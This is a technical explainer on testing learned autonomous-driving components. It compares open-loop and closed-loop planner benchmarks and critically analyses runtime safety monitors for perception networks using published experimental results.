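ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ‖.

Final displacement error uses only the last point.

Suppose a human driver passes a parked truck in a straight line at 5 metres a second, leaving a gap of 0.8 metres. The recording has a point every half second for four seconds. Two plans run parallel to the recorded path, one a metre further from the truck and the other a metre closer. Both have an ADE of exactly 1 metre, but the second hits the truck. A third plan brakes steadily and stops safely short of the truck after two seconds, but its ADE is about 6.8 metres, nearly seven times that of the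 plan that crashes.

Some tests let a model propose several trajectories and score only the one closest to the recording. Waymo used 12 trajectories per road user in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). This scoring is fairer to a model that produces several reasonable options, but a car can drive only one of them.

### How small errors compound

An open-loop test also puts the car back on the human driver's path at every step, which doesn't happen on the road. If a planner steers slightly too far right there, the car is soon 30 centimetres from where the human would have been. The camera's view of the lane is then from an angle that is rare in the training data, so the planner is more likely to make another mistake and take the car even further from familiar views.

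Researchers have studied this problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the best-known result. If each decision receives a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, then over *T* decisions the learner's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε.

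*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The learner makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If it never recovers, it gets all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward wrong. Summing over *t* gives roughly *T*²ε/2 expected mistakes when *T*ε is small. A planner that makes 10 decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 would then make an expected 0.5 bad decisions in ten seconds and 48 in a hundred seconds. If its mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

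This bound is a worst case. Some tasks reach it, but the theorem doesn't show that driving is one of them, and a car that drifts 30 centimetres can often steer back. Ross and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert could quickly recover from any single mistake and ε is measured in the situations the learner itself gets into. Their training method, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation that arose, and retrains the learner on the answers. An open-loop test measures error only where the human drove, so it doesn't measure the ε used in this guarantee.

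*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that growth is linear if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, one set of rules applies at every step, and the learner could in principle represent the expert exactly. Human drivers don't meet the first condition, so error can still grow quadratically when a planner imitates them.

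Steering may be harder still, because a steering angle can take any value in a range and a learner will never match it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error of a simple, smooth learner can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Learners can avoid this growth if they commit to several actions at a time or if their training data varies enough around the expert's usual path. The theory therefore doesn't establish how fast errors will grow in a particular car, but it does show that a low error on human-driven paths is not enough by itself to infer good driving.

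### What happened when the planners drove

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how far the two kinds of test agree. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, while an automated expert controlled the speed. They calculated each network's squared steering error on recorded drives and had it attempt 25 trips in a town not used in training. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included two side-facing cameras, whose images resemble the view from a car that has strayed off course.

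Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts a second in a bend barely changes an average over hours of driving.

Codevilla and colleagues also found error measures that did better, with correlations of about 0.65. Two of these did worse on a harder benchmark, where *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with overall driving quality. The paper's new measure had a correlation of 0.69.

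The disagreement was sharper on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners on 1,118 of its scenarios. Each planner received a correct map and the correct positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the scores. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

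| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replay their recorded movements | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a network) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

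The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance, beat every learned planner in closed-loop tests but came last in open-loop tests. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score of any planner, is a small network that receives only the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly but drifted off the road as its errors accumulated.

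A planner's open-loop score can improve without any change in how the car drives. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues created PDM-Hybrid by giving PDM-Closed a network that adjusts only the later points. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, but the car's manoeuvres stayed the same.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) points out that the reacting cars in nuPlan follow a formula similar to IDM's, which may favour a planner built on the same assumptions. That can't fully explain IDM's win, because IDM still narrowly led the learned planners, by 76 to 73, when the other cars replayed their recorded movements.

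Other researchers found that a planner could score well on recordings without camera or lidar input. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), which used a popular set of recorded drives, a small network without either had an average displacement error about 20% lower than planners that used perception, although those planners had fewer collisions. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the car's past path from the inputs because a human had driven it, leaving only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". The resulting planner's average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.46 for UniAD and 0.37 for VAD, another leading planner.

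Li and colleagues then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. The network could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading instead raised the error to 3.19 metres. They attributed this partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. Plans from the network without cameras crossed the edge of the road more often than UniAD's, at 2.93% against 1.59%. UniAD's optional final step, which moves the plan away from other road users, reduced predicted collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

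The best evidence that open-loop scores track closed-loop performance comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, which compares models that share one architecture and differ mainly in size and training. As Waymo used more computing power for training, open-loop error and the number of failed closed-loop scenarios fell together. This comparison is more controlled than ranking unrelated planners, and it suggests that a developer can use open-loop scores to track progress within one family of models. But a scenario counted as failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver did. The progress conditions measure resemblance to the recording, so some agreement with open-loop error is built into the results.

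### Benchmarks between the two kinds of test

*NAVSIM* (2024) keeps real recordings but changes the marking. It simulates the planned path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and scores the result as

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, however close it is to the human driver's. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this evaluation as open-loop, because the planner plans only once and never has to respond to the results of its plan.

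The second version of NAVSIM also tests how well a planner recovers after straying from the human driver's path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions, up to two metres to either side of that path. The planner first plans from the real images, then from the rendered ones. The score gives the most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan would have taken the car. Across 83 planners, these scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage method. The test needed about 13 runs of the planner per scenario, while closed-loop simulation needed 80.

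The change removed most of the reward for ignoring the road. On the benchmark's public leaderboard in March 2026, a planner that used only the car's own motion scored 14.1 out of 100, and the best camera-based entry, DrivoR, scored 54.5. DrivoR's lane-keeping score fell from 94.8 on the real images to 56.0 on the rendered ones, so even the best camera-based planner was much worse at keeping its lane once the car left the human driver's path.

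Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop: it runs in CARLA, where other road users react. It has 220 short routes, each built around one difficult situation. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results to see which tests on recorded driving predict this score. Across seven planners, displacement error and driving score had a rank correlation of −0.36, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Across eight planners, NAVSIM score and driving score had a rank correlation of 0.90.

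That is a large improvement, though it is based on eight planners with different cameras and training data. One exception is SafeDrive, which had the best collision and road-keeping scores of the eight on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the scoring rules behind these results report slow driving separately, so the cause is uncertain.

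Under the alternative rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50, and each slow-driving infraction multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving infractions multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A high driving score therefore means that a planner balances speed and safety the way the designers weighted them, and a safety argument would need collisions reported separately. Guan and colleagues make the related point that good scores on nuScenes, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive support different claims.

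### When a perception error becomes a hazard

A perception component's score can also fail to reflect how safely the vehicle drives, even though each image has a right answer. Suppose a car travels at 30 km/h and its detector misses a pedestrian in the road for one second. If the pedestrian is 80 metres away, the car covers 8.3 metres in that second and still has about 72 metres to stop. It needs only six, with hard braking and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the pedestrian is 8 metres away, the car could have stopped with two metres to spare had the detector worked, but after the one-second miss it hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h. At 10 frames a second, both cases add the same ten errors to the detector's score.

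Some errors are harmless at any distance. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it. They also stress that a system made of reliable components can still have an accident because of how the components interact. Waymo's account of its school-bus recall describes such a case.

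Whether an error is dangerous depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. We can picture a space in which each point pairs a scenario, such as a pedestrian 8 metres ahead at 30 km/h, with a sequence of outputs from the learned component, such as ten missed frames. The hazard boundary separates the pairs that lead the vehicle into a hazard from those that do not. *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) treats this boundary as probabilistic because simulated pedestrians move partly at random, so the same pair can end differently from one run to the next.

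If engineers knew the boundary, they could require only that a detector's errors stay on the safe side of it, rather than that the detector never err. Finding the boundary is hard because the space has many dimensions and checking each point takes a computationally intensive simulation. Engineers also can't assume that the points around a safe one are safe, because a neural network can produce very different outputs from similar inputs. Sharifi's method divides the search into smaller searches that evolve together, and it found more of the boundary than a standard genetic algorithm did. But the boundary depends on the whole vehicle. A new planner that brakes later would move it, and errors that used to be harmless could become dangerous even if the detector stayed the same.

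### How much closed-loop simulation repairs

Closed-loop simulation addresses both criticisms of displacement error, because the planner can take any path that works and its mistakes can accumulate. It can also show which perception errors matter, if the simulator produces realistic ones. But how strongly a good result supports a claim of safety depends on how closely the simulator resembles the road and which situations it includes.

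The other cars in the simulation are one weak point. Cars that replay a recording can drive into a test car that has slowed down more than the human did. According to *NuPlan* (2021), earlier work had traced the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to such unresponsive traffic. Dauner and colleagues find that cars that react by formula are unrealistically passive, because they never leave the centre of the lane. In the table above, the human drivers' recorded paths score 94 with replayed traffic and 80 with reacting traffic. The paths are identical in both tests, so the 14-point difference, which is larger than the gap between many competing planners, comes from the simulated traffic.

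Sensor images are another problem. nuPlan leaves them out of its closed-loop tests, and artists and engineers build CARLA's streets by hand. Rendering from real recordings looks more promising. Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images. Its score fell just from 62.3 to 61.0 when they replaced the real images with rendered ones from the same positions. It fell to 44.2 when they moved the viewpoint off the human driver's path, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar position.

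That supports using rendered images to test planning, but it gives weaker support for using them to test perception. The same planner's accuracy in mapping the road and vehicles around it fell from 46.0 to 37.6 on the rendered images. Cao and colleagues also removed scenes with water droplets or flare on the cameras before reconstruction. This is sensible for getting a clean reconstruction, but it leaves out conditions in which a detector is likely to fail.

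Researchers have mostly checked these benchmarks against one another. The 80% figure for pseudo-simulation measures agreement with nuPlan, including nuPlan's passive traffic, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict how real vehicles perform. Codevilla and colleagues said in 2018 that a similar study with physical vehicles would be very valuable. Individual measures can also lose their meaning when developers move them between benchmarks. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that nuPlan's comfort check has spread to closed-loop tests without anyone asking whether it still measures what it was calibrated to measure.

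Better rendering and traffic would still leave a finite list of scenarios. Bench2Drive's 220 routes cover 44 types of situation, with five routes for each. The best planner in Wang and colleagues' collection completed about 71% of the routes without an infraction, and the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run. By the zero-failure formula, a planner that completed all five routes of one type could still fail on up to 45% of similar ones, even if the designers had picked the five at random. A simulator also won't contain a low-mounted stop arm unless somebody thought to model one.

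## What does each stage of monitoring check, and how many errors do the stages catch?

Runtime monitors work on inputs that nobody tested, so they may catch errors that test sets and simulators miss. But they don't have the ground truth, so they have to rely on signs that often accompany errors.

In multi-stage monitoring, developers apply several monitors in sequence, each of which checks something different. Dario and colleagues first apply rules for the ODD, then check the input image, and finally check the network's internal values. The rules and the image check can reject an image before the network runs. Developers can also compare outputs over time and between sensors.

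### Rules on the vehicle and its surroundings

An ODD monitor compares measurements with fixed limits. For the stop-arm detector, it could check that the car is on a mapped city street, that the time is between dawn and dusk, and that the weather service reports no snow. The monitor raises an alarm if a measurement breaks any limit. These rules are not learned, so engineers can verify them like conventional software.

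Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tested such rules on a drone with a network that finds people on the ground, using mannequins for safety. The drone had to stay inside a permitted area, fly between 20 and 50 metres up at no more than 10 metres a second, and keep its camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The team labelled 587 images from twelve flights. Across all the images, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. On images that met the limits, those figures rose to 96% and 87%.

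That is a large improvement, but the team had deliberately created some gross violations of the rules by flying at 80 metres and tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The network still missed 13% of the people when every rule was satisfied. Rules also can't cover conditions that the vehicle doesn't measure. The ODD in Dario and colleagues' landing task requires clear daylight and good weather, but their images came without weather data, so their monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angles.

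### Measuring the input image

The next stage checks whether the image resembles the training images. Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy is −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*, divided by its maximum of 8. It is low when most pixels have similar grey levels, as in a low-contrast image.
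- Edges is the share of pixels that score at least 25 out of 255 after a filter that responds to abrupt changes in brightness.

The developers calculate these numbers for every training image, fit a smooth curve to each property's values, and choose cut-offs near the ends of the curve. For example, if only 1% of training images have a brightness below 0.2, a darker image triggers an alarm. Dario and colleagues use the same four properties and reject an image if any of them is out of range. Separate limits can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values, so Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average while allowing for how the properties vary together.

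On one flight, the team blurred the images by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge value did. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 in the images taken within the ODD without tape. A monitor without the edge measure would have missed the blur.

Four numbers describe the quality of an image much better than its content. A bus with its stop arm out has almost the same brightness and entropy as one with its arm folded. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) survey more elaborate input checks, including autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal images. A badly rebuilt image suggests an unusual scene. They warn that an autoencoder may learn different features from the network it monitors, even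 if both train on the same images.

Another approach is to train the monitor to predict how well the component performs. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that classifies road signs. They added haze to images by replacing each pixel value *x* with (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*, where *C* is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength, and also blurred the images. They measured the classifier's accuracy at each combination of haze and blur and sorted the combinations into three categories. Above 70% accuracy the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it must slow down, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person. A second network, the monitor, learns to predict the category from the image alone.

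This links the alarm only to average performance under a type of condition. In haze that leaves the classifier 75% accurate, even a perfect monitor of this kind would let the car drive normally while the classifier misread a quarter of the signs.

### Checks inside the network

A network processes an image in layers, and each neuron in a layer produces a number. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a simple way to monitor these numbers. After training, engineers run every training image through the network and record the smallest and largest values of each neuron in a chosen layer. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm if any of these neurons produces a value outside its recorded range.

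These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. A single box can contain large regions far from the values any training image produced, so some versions sort the training values into groups and draw a smaller box around each group. Dario and colleagues do this, using only the values from correct detections.

A different version records which neurons are "on", meaning above a threshold. If three neurons produced only the patterns 110 and 011 during training, the pattern 111 triggers an alarm, even though each neuron has been on before. A monitor that checks each neuron's range separately could miss that combination.

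Slight changes in light can push a neuron's value just outside its range and cause a false alarm. To prevent this, Cheng calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed by up to a small amount Δ, and widens the ranges accordingly. The monitor then provably never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training image. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before.

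At 10 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 0.125% would still mean 45 false alarms an hour. The proof also covers only false alarms and doesn't show that the monitor catches errors. Some of the monitors Cheng tried raised no false alarms, but they rarely raised any alarms.

### Comparing outputs over time and between sensors

If a detector reports a pedestrian in one frame, nothing in the next and a pedestrian again in the one after, at least one of the outputs is probably wrong, because real objects don't vanish and reappear that quickly. A monitor can check for this flicker, for a label that changes from "car" to "truck" and back, or for a pedestrian box that is much larger than pedestrians normally appear in that part of the image.

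Ferreira and colleagues also describe comparisons between sensors. A second camera with a slightly different view can reveal an object that the detector found in only one of the two images. Lidar can show that something solid occupies a space the camera network labelled as empty road. These comparisons work well for checking shape and position but much less well for checking meaning. Lidar can confirm that a sign is there, for example, but not what is printed on it.

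Some newer driving models produce a written explanation as well as a trajectory, so a monitor can check whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. When Opus 5.5 compared the explanation with only the trajectory's raw coordinates, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.61. F1 combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of mismatches caught, and a perfect score is 1. The score rose to 0.82 when the judge also received the car's position relative to its lane, partly because it could then distinguish following a bend from changing lanes. However, the explanation and trajectory can match and both be wrong, as when the model overlooks a stop arm, writes that the road is clear and drives on.

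### When a missed object leaves nothing to check

The stop-arm detector always produces an output and a confidence score for a monitor to examine. Most perception networks instead produce a list of objects. They propose many candidate boxes, score each one and discard those below a threshold. If a pedestrian's box scores too low, or the network never proposes one, the list is the same as it would be on an empty street.

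Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested how well confidence scores work in this situation. They ran a lidar-based detector on recorded drives from nuScenes and counted a frame as an error if the detector missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. Their baseline monitor raises an alarm when the detector's highest confidence score is low. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a random error frame as more suspicious than a random error-free one. It scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and therefore a higher top score. For example, the detector may miss one pedestrian in a crowd and be very sure of the rest.

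A flicker check can help only if the detector found the pedestrian a moment earlier. If it never did, a monitor has to rely on other sensors or on the network's internal values for the whole scene, which exist even when the network draws no box.

### The Dependability Cage

The side-by-side perception networks that Aslam and colleagues use belong to the Connected Dependability Cage, a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. Its function monitor calculates a safe zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It then compares the type, distance and dimensions that the networks output for each object in the zone. The permitted differences come from an analysis of what could cause an accident, and a majority vote among the networks determines which one to exclude. Comparing only objects in this zone prevents alarms about distant objects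 that don't yet matter.

An anomaly monitor checks whether the current scene was covered during development. It uses autoencoders or similar networks to find parts of the camera image that differ from the training data. When it raises an alarm, the car is supposed to switch to the rule-based lidar fallback. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Using these rough shapes, the car can continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the perception networks.

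The team tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network detected a truck and the lidar network detected no vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. Two networks can't form a majority when they disagree, so the monitor can detect the disagreement but can't identify which network is wrong.

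In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The design is meant to improve over time in this way, but repeating one scene can't show whether the network would recognise other people lying in other roads. If it wouldn't, the monitor could stop raising alarms for people the network still fails to recognise.

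Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative. They tested each monitor separately, gave no error rates, and had not yet validated the switch to the fallback. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version without an anomaly monitor. That version checked the sharpness of the camera image and used lidar to look for obstacles in the safe zone. It could trigger an emergency stop, which only a human safety driver could release.

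Designing the car's response to an alarm may be harder than designing the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple backup is often impossible when the car needs learned perception to know where things are. The usual alternatives are handing over to a human, who may react too slowly, and emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway, so false alarms can cause accidents as well as delays.

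### Three stages on 2,212 runway images

Dario and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes in their landing task. Their test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. Each image showed exactly one runway. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it, and then sorted the images by whether the network was right and whether the monitors accepted them. They report three measures, each as a share of all images:

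- Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitors reject.
- Residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitors accept.
- Availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitors reject.

The last column below is not in the paper. It is the residual hazard divided by the share of images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images (calculated) |
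|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box check on internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD rules + input check | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD rules + box check | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Input check + box check | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

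With all three stages, unflagged errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, so the monitors caught nearly half of the errors. They also rejected images that the network got right, which made up 31.1% of all images. In total, they rejected 40.8% of images and accepted 59.2%. The network was wrong on about 17.7% of the accepted images (10.5/59.2), so an aircraft that used only accepted outputs would get a wrong one almost as often as an aircraft with no monitor (20.2%).

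Most of the fall in residual hazard came from accepting fewer images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have lowered the residual hazard to about 12.0%. Choosing which images to reject lowered it by a further 1.5 percentage points. The input check did no better than random rejection, since the error rate among accepted images was slightly lower with only the ODD rules and the box check than with all three stages.

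The ODD rules are meant to keep the system out of conditions it wasn't designed for, even if the network's outputs there are correct, so not all of their rejections of correct outputs are mistakes. Among the images that passed the ODD rules, the other two stages caught about a third of the errors and rejected about a quarter of the correct outputs.

The box check may have had nothing to examine in many of the wrong images. The network's precision of 86.9% and recall of 78.1% imply about 260 wrong boxes in the whole test set, but it was wrong on about 447 images. In at least 180 or so of those, it must have drawn no box at all. (The paper's figures don't quite fit together, because missing 21.9% of the runways should make at least 21.9% of the images wrong, not 20.2%. The difference is too small to affect this point.)

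In landing, a rule that flags every image without a box would catch all of these cases, because the ODD guarantees one fully visible runway. None of the three monitors includes that rule. A car's monitor can't use an equivalent rule, because a street can contain any number of pedestrians, including none.

These percentages are a poor guide to how monitors would perform in cars. Dario and colleagues used a small detector and chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and more advanced monitors could do much better. They also judged each image separately, whereas a vehicle receives a stream of images and can often tolerate one rejected frame. They consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

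### The same monitors on corrupted images

The team then damaged the test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three levels of severity. The ODD rules couldn't detect this, because the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same. The input check did far better than before, flagging nearly every error in six of the 15 damaged versions.

It did so by rejecting almost every image in those six versions, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The table shows four of the 15 versions, with percentages calculated from the paper's results.

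| Damage | Images the network gets wrong | Input check: errors caught | Input check: correct outputs rejected | Box check: errors caught | Box check: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

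The input check detects damage to the image, whether or not the network makes an error. With severe noise, the network was wrong four times in five, so stopping was sensible. With mild noise, the network was right about two thirds of the time, but the check still rejected nearly everything. In mild fog and medium frosted blur, the check rejected a larger share of the correct outputs than of the wrong ones, so the accepted outputs were slightly less reliable than the network's outputs overall.

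Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable because such damage is rare. That is reasonable for a failing camera, but fog is common in many places, and a car that rejects four in ten of its correct outputs in haze won't be much use there.

The box check caught only 6% of the errors in images with severe noise. A likely reason is that the network often drew no box in these images. Dario and colleagues conclude that clearly abnormal images should go to the input check first, which leaves the box check to make finer distinctions among the rest.

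### Results on road scenes and street photographs

The best direct comparison for driving is TRIM, a monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues built to detect frames where the lidar detector misses a road user. It summarises the values in each channel of the detector's early layers with five statistics, such as the average and the maximum. A small network then checks four successive summaries, spanning 1.5 seconds, for signs of a miss. The team trained it on 22,507 frames and tested it on 6,019 from other drives. A miss occurred in 15.25% of the test frames.

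TRIM had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor using one frame at a time. The cost of a high catch rate is severe:

| Share of error frames caught | Share of error-free frames rejected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the 50% setting, TRIM does better than the three runway monitors together, which caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct outputs, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. At the 95% setting, the error rate among accepted frames would fall from 15.25% to about 3.6%, but the monitor would accept only about one frame in five. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supplementary signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

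A more favourable result comes from general photographs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal values of an object detector with those of DINO, a large network trained on images without labels. The monitor learns to map the two sets of values close together when the detector finds everyone in the picture and far apart when the detector misses someone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in the full set of test photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted at a setting meant to give 5% false alarms.

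Comparing a detector with a second, more broadly trained network therefore looks more promising than looking for unusual brightness. But the detector still missed more than one in seven people in the accepted photographs, and the 84.5% excludes everyone in the rejected ones. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded photographs, where the detector has more people to miss. In accepted photographs with rain, snow or fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people. The photographs also come from a general collection, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work from a moving car.

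### Do the stages add up?

Adding more monitors is very effective if they fail independently. Three independent monitors that each catch half of all errors would together catch 87.5%. If all three catch the same half, together they catch 50%, no more than one monitor would alone.

In the runway experiment, the ODD rules caught 22.8% of the errors, the input check 20.3% and the box check 19.8%. If these catches were independent, the three stages together would miss 0.772 × 0.797 × 0.802 of the errors, or about 49%, and catch 51%. They caught 48%, which is close to independence. The gap is about 11 images out of 447 and may be chance. Dario and colleagues describe the combined gains as nearly the sum of the separate ones, which is generous, since that sum would be 63%.

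Even if the three monitors are nearly independent on average, there may be a large share of errors that none of them can detect. Suppose that none can detect one fifth of the errors, and that their chances of catching the rest are independent. If each monitor's overall catch rate stayed the same, the three together would again catch 48%. The experiment can't distinguish this from a slight overlap spread across all the errors. The difference would matter a great deal to a developer who hoped to reach 99% by adding more stages of the same kind, because no number of them would catch the undetectable fifth.

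The low-mounted stop arm could easily be such a case. The bus is on a permitted street in permitted weather, so the ODD check raises no alarm. The image has ordinary brightness and plenty of edges. If the network fails to detect the arm, its internal values may closely resemble those for a bus with its arm folded, and it may give the same wrong output in every frame, without flicker. Every stage could then miss the error while working as designed.

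Monitors make the same mistakes when they share a sensor, training data or a method of judging. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts*, two versions of its monitor used the same language model as judge. One had extra information about the lane, but both took mild acceleration to mean that the car was closing the gap to the vehicle ahead, and both wrongly reported a mismatch. The Dependability Cage removes one common cause of failure by comparing camera with lidar, but this comparison can't reveal an object that both networks miss, because they don't disagree about it.

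### When a better driver weakens its monitor

A monitor's catch rate also depends on which errors the component makes, and training changes those errors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in the CARLA simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A learned controller drove the car from camera images, while a separate monitor with fixed rules used lidar to spot obstacles and brake. The team saved the controller at five points during training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips.

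They first ran each trip without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. If it crashed, they replayed the trip and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before the collision. The share of crashes that it prevented is its coverage. These are the results for two of the five versions with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
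| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

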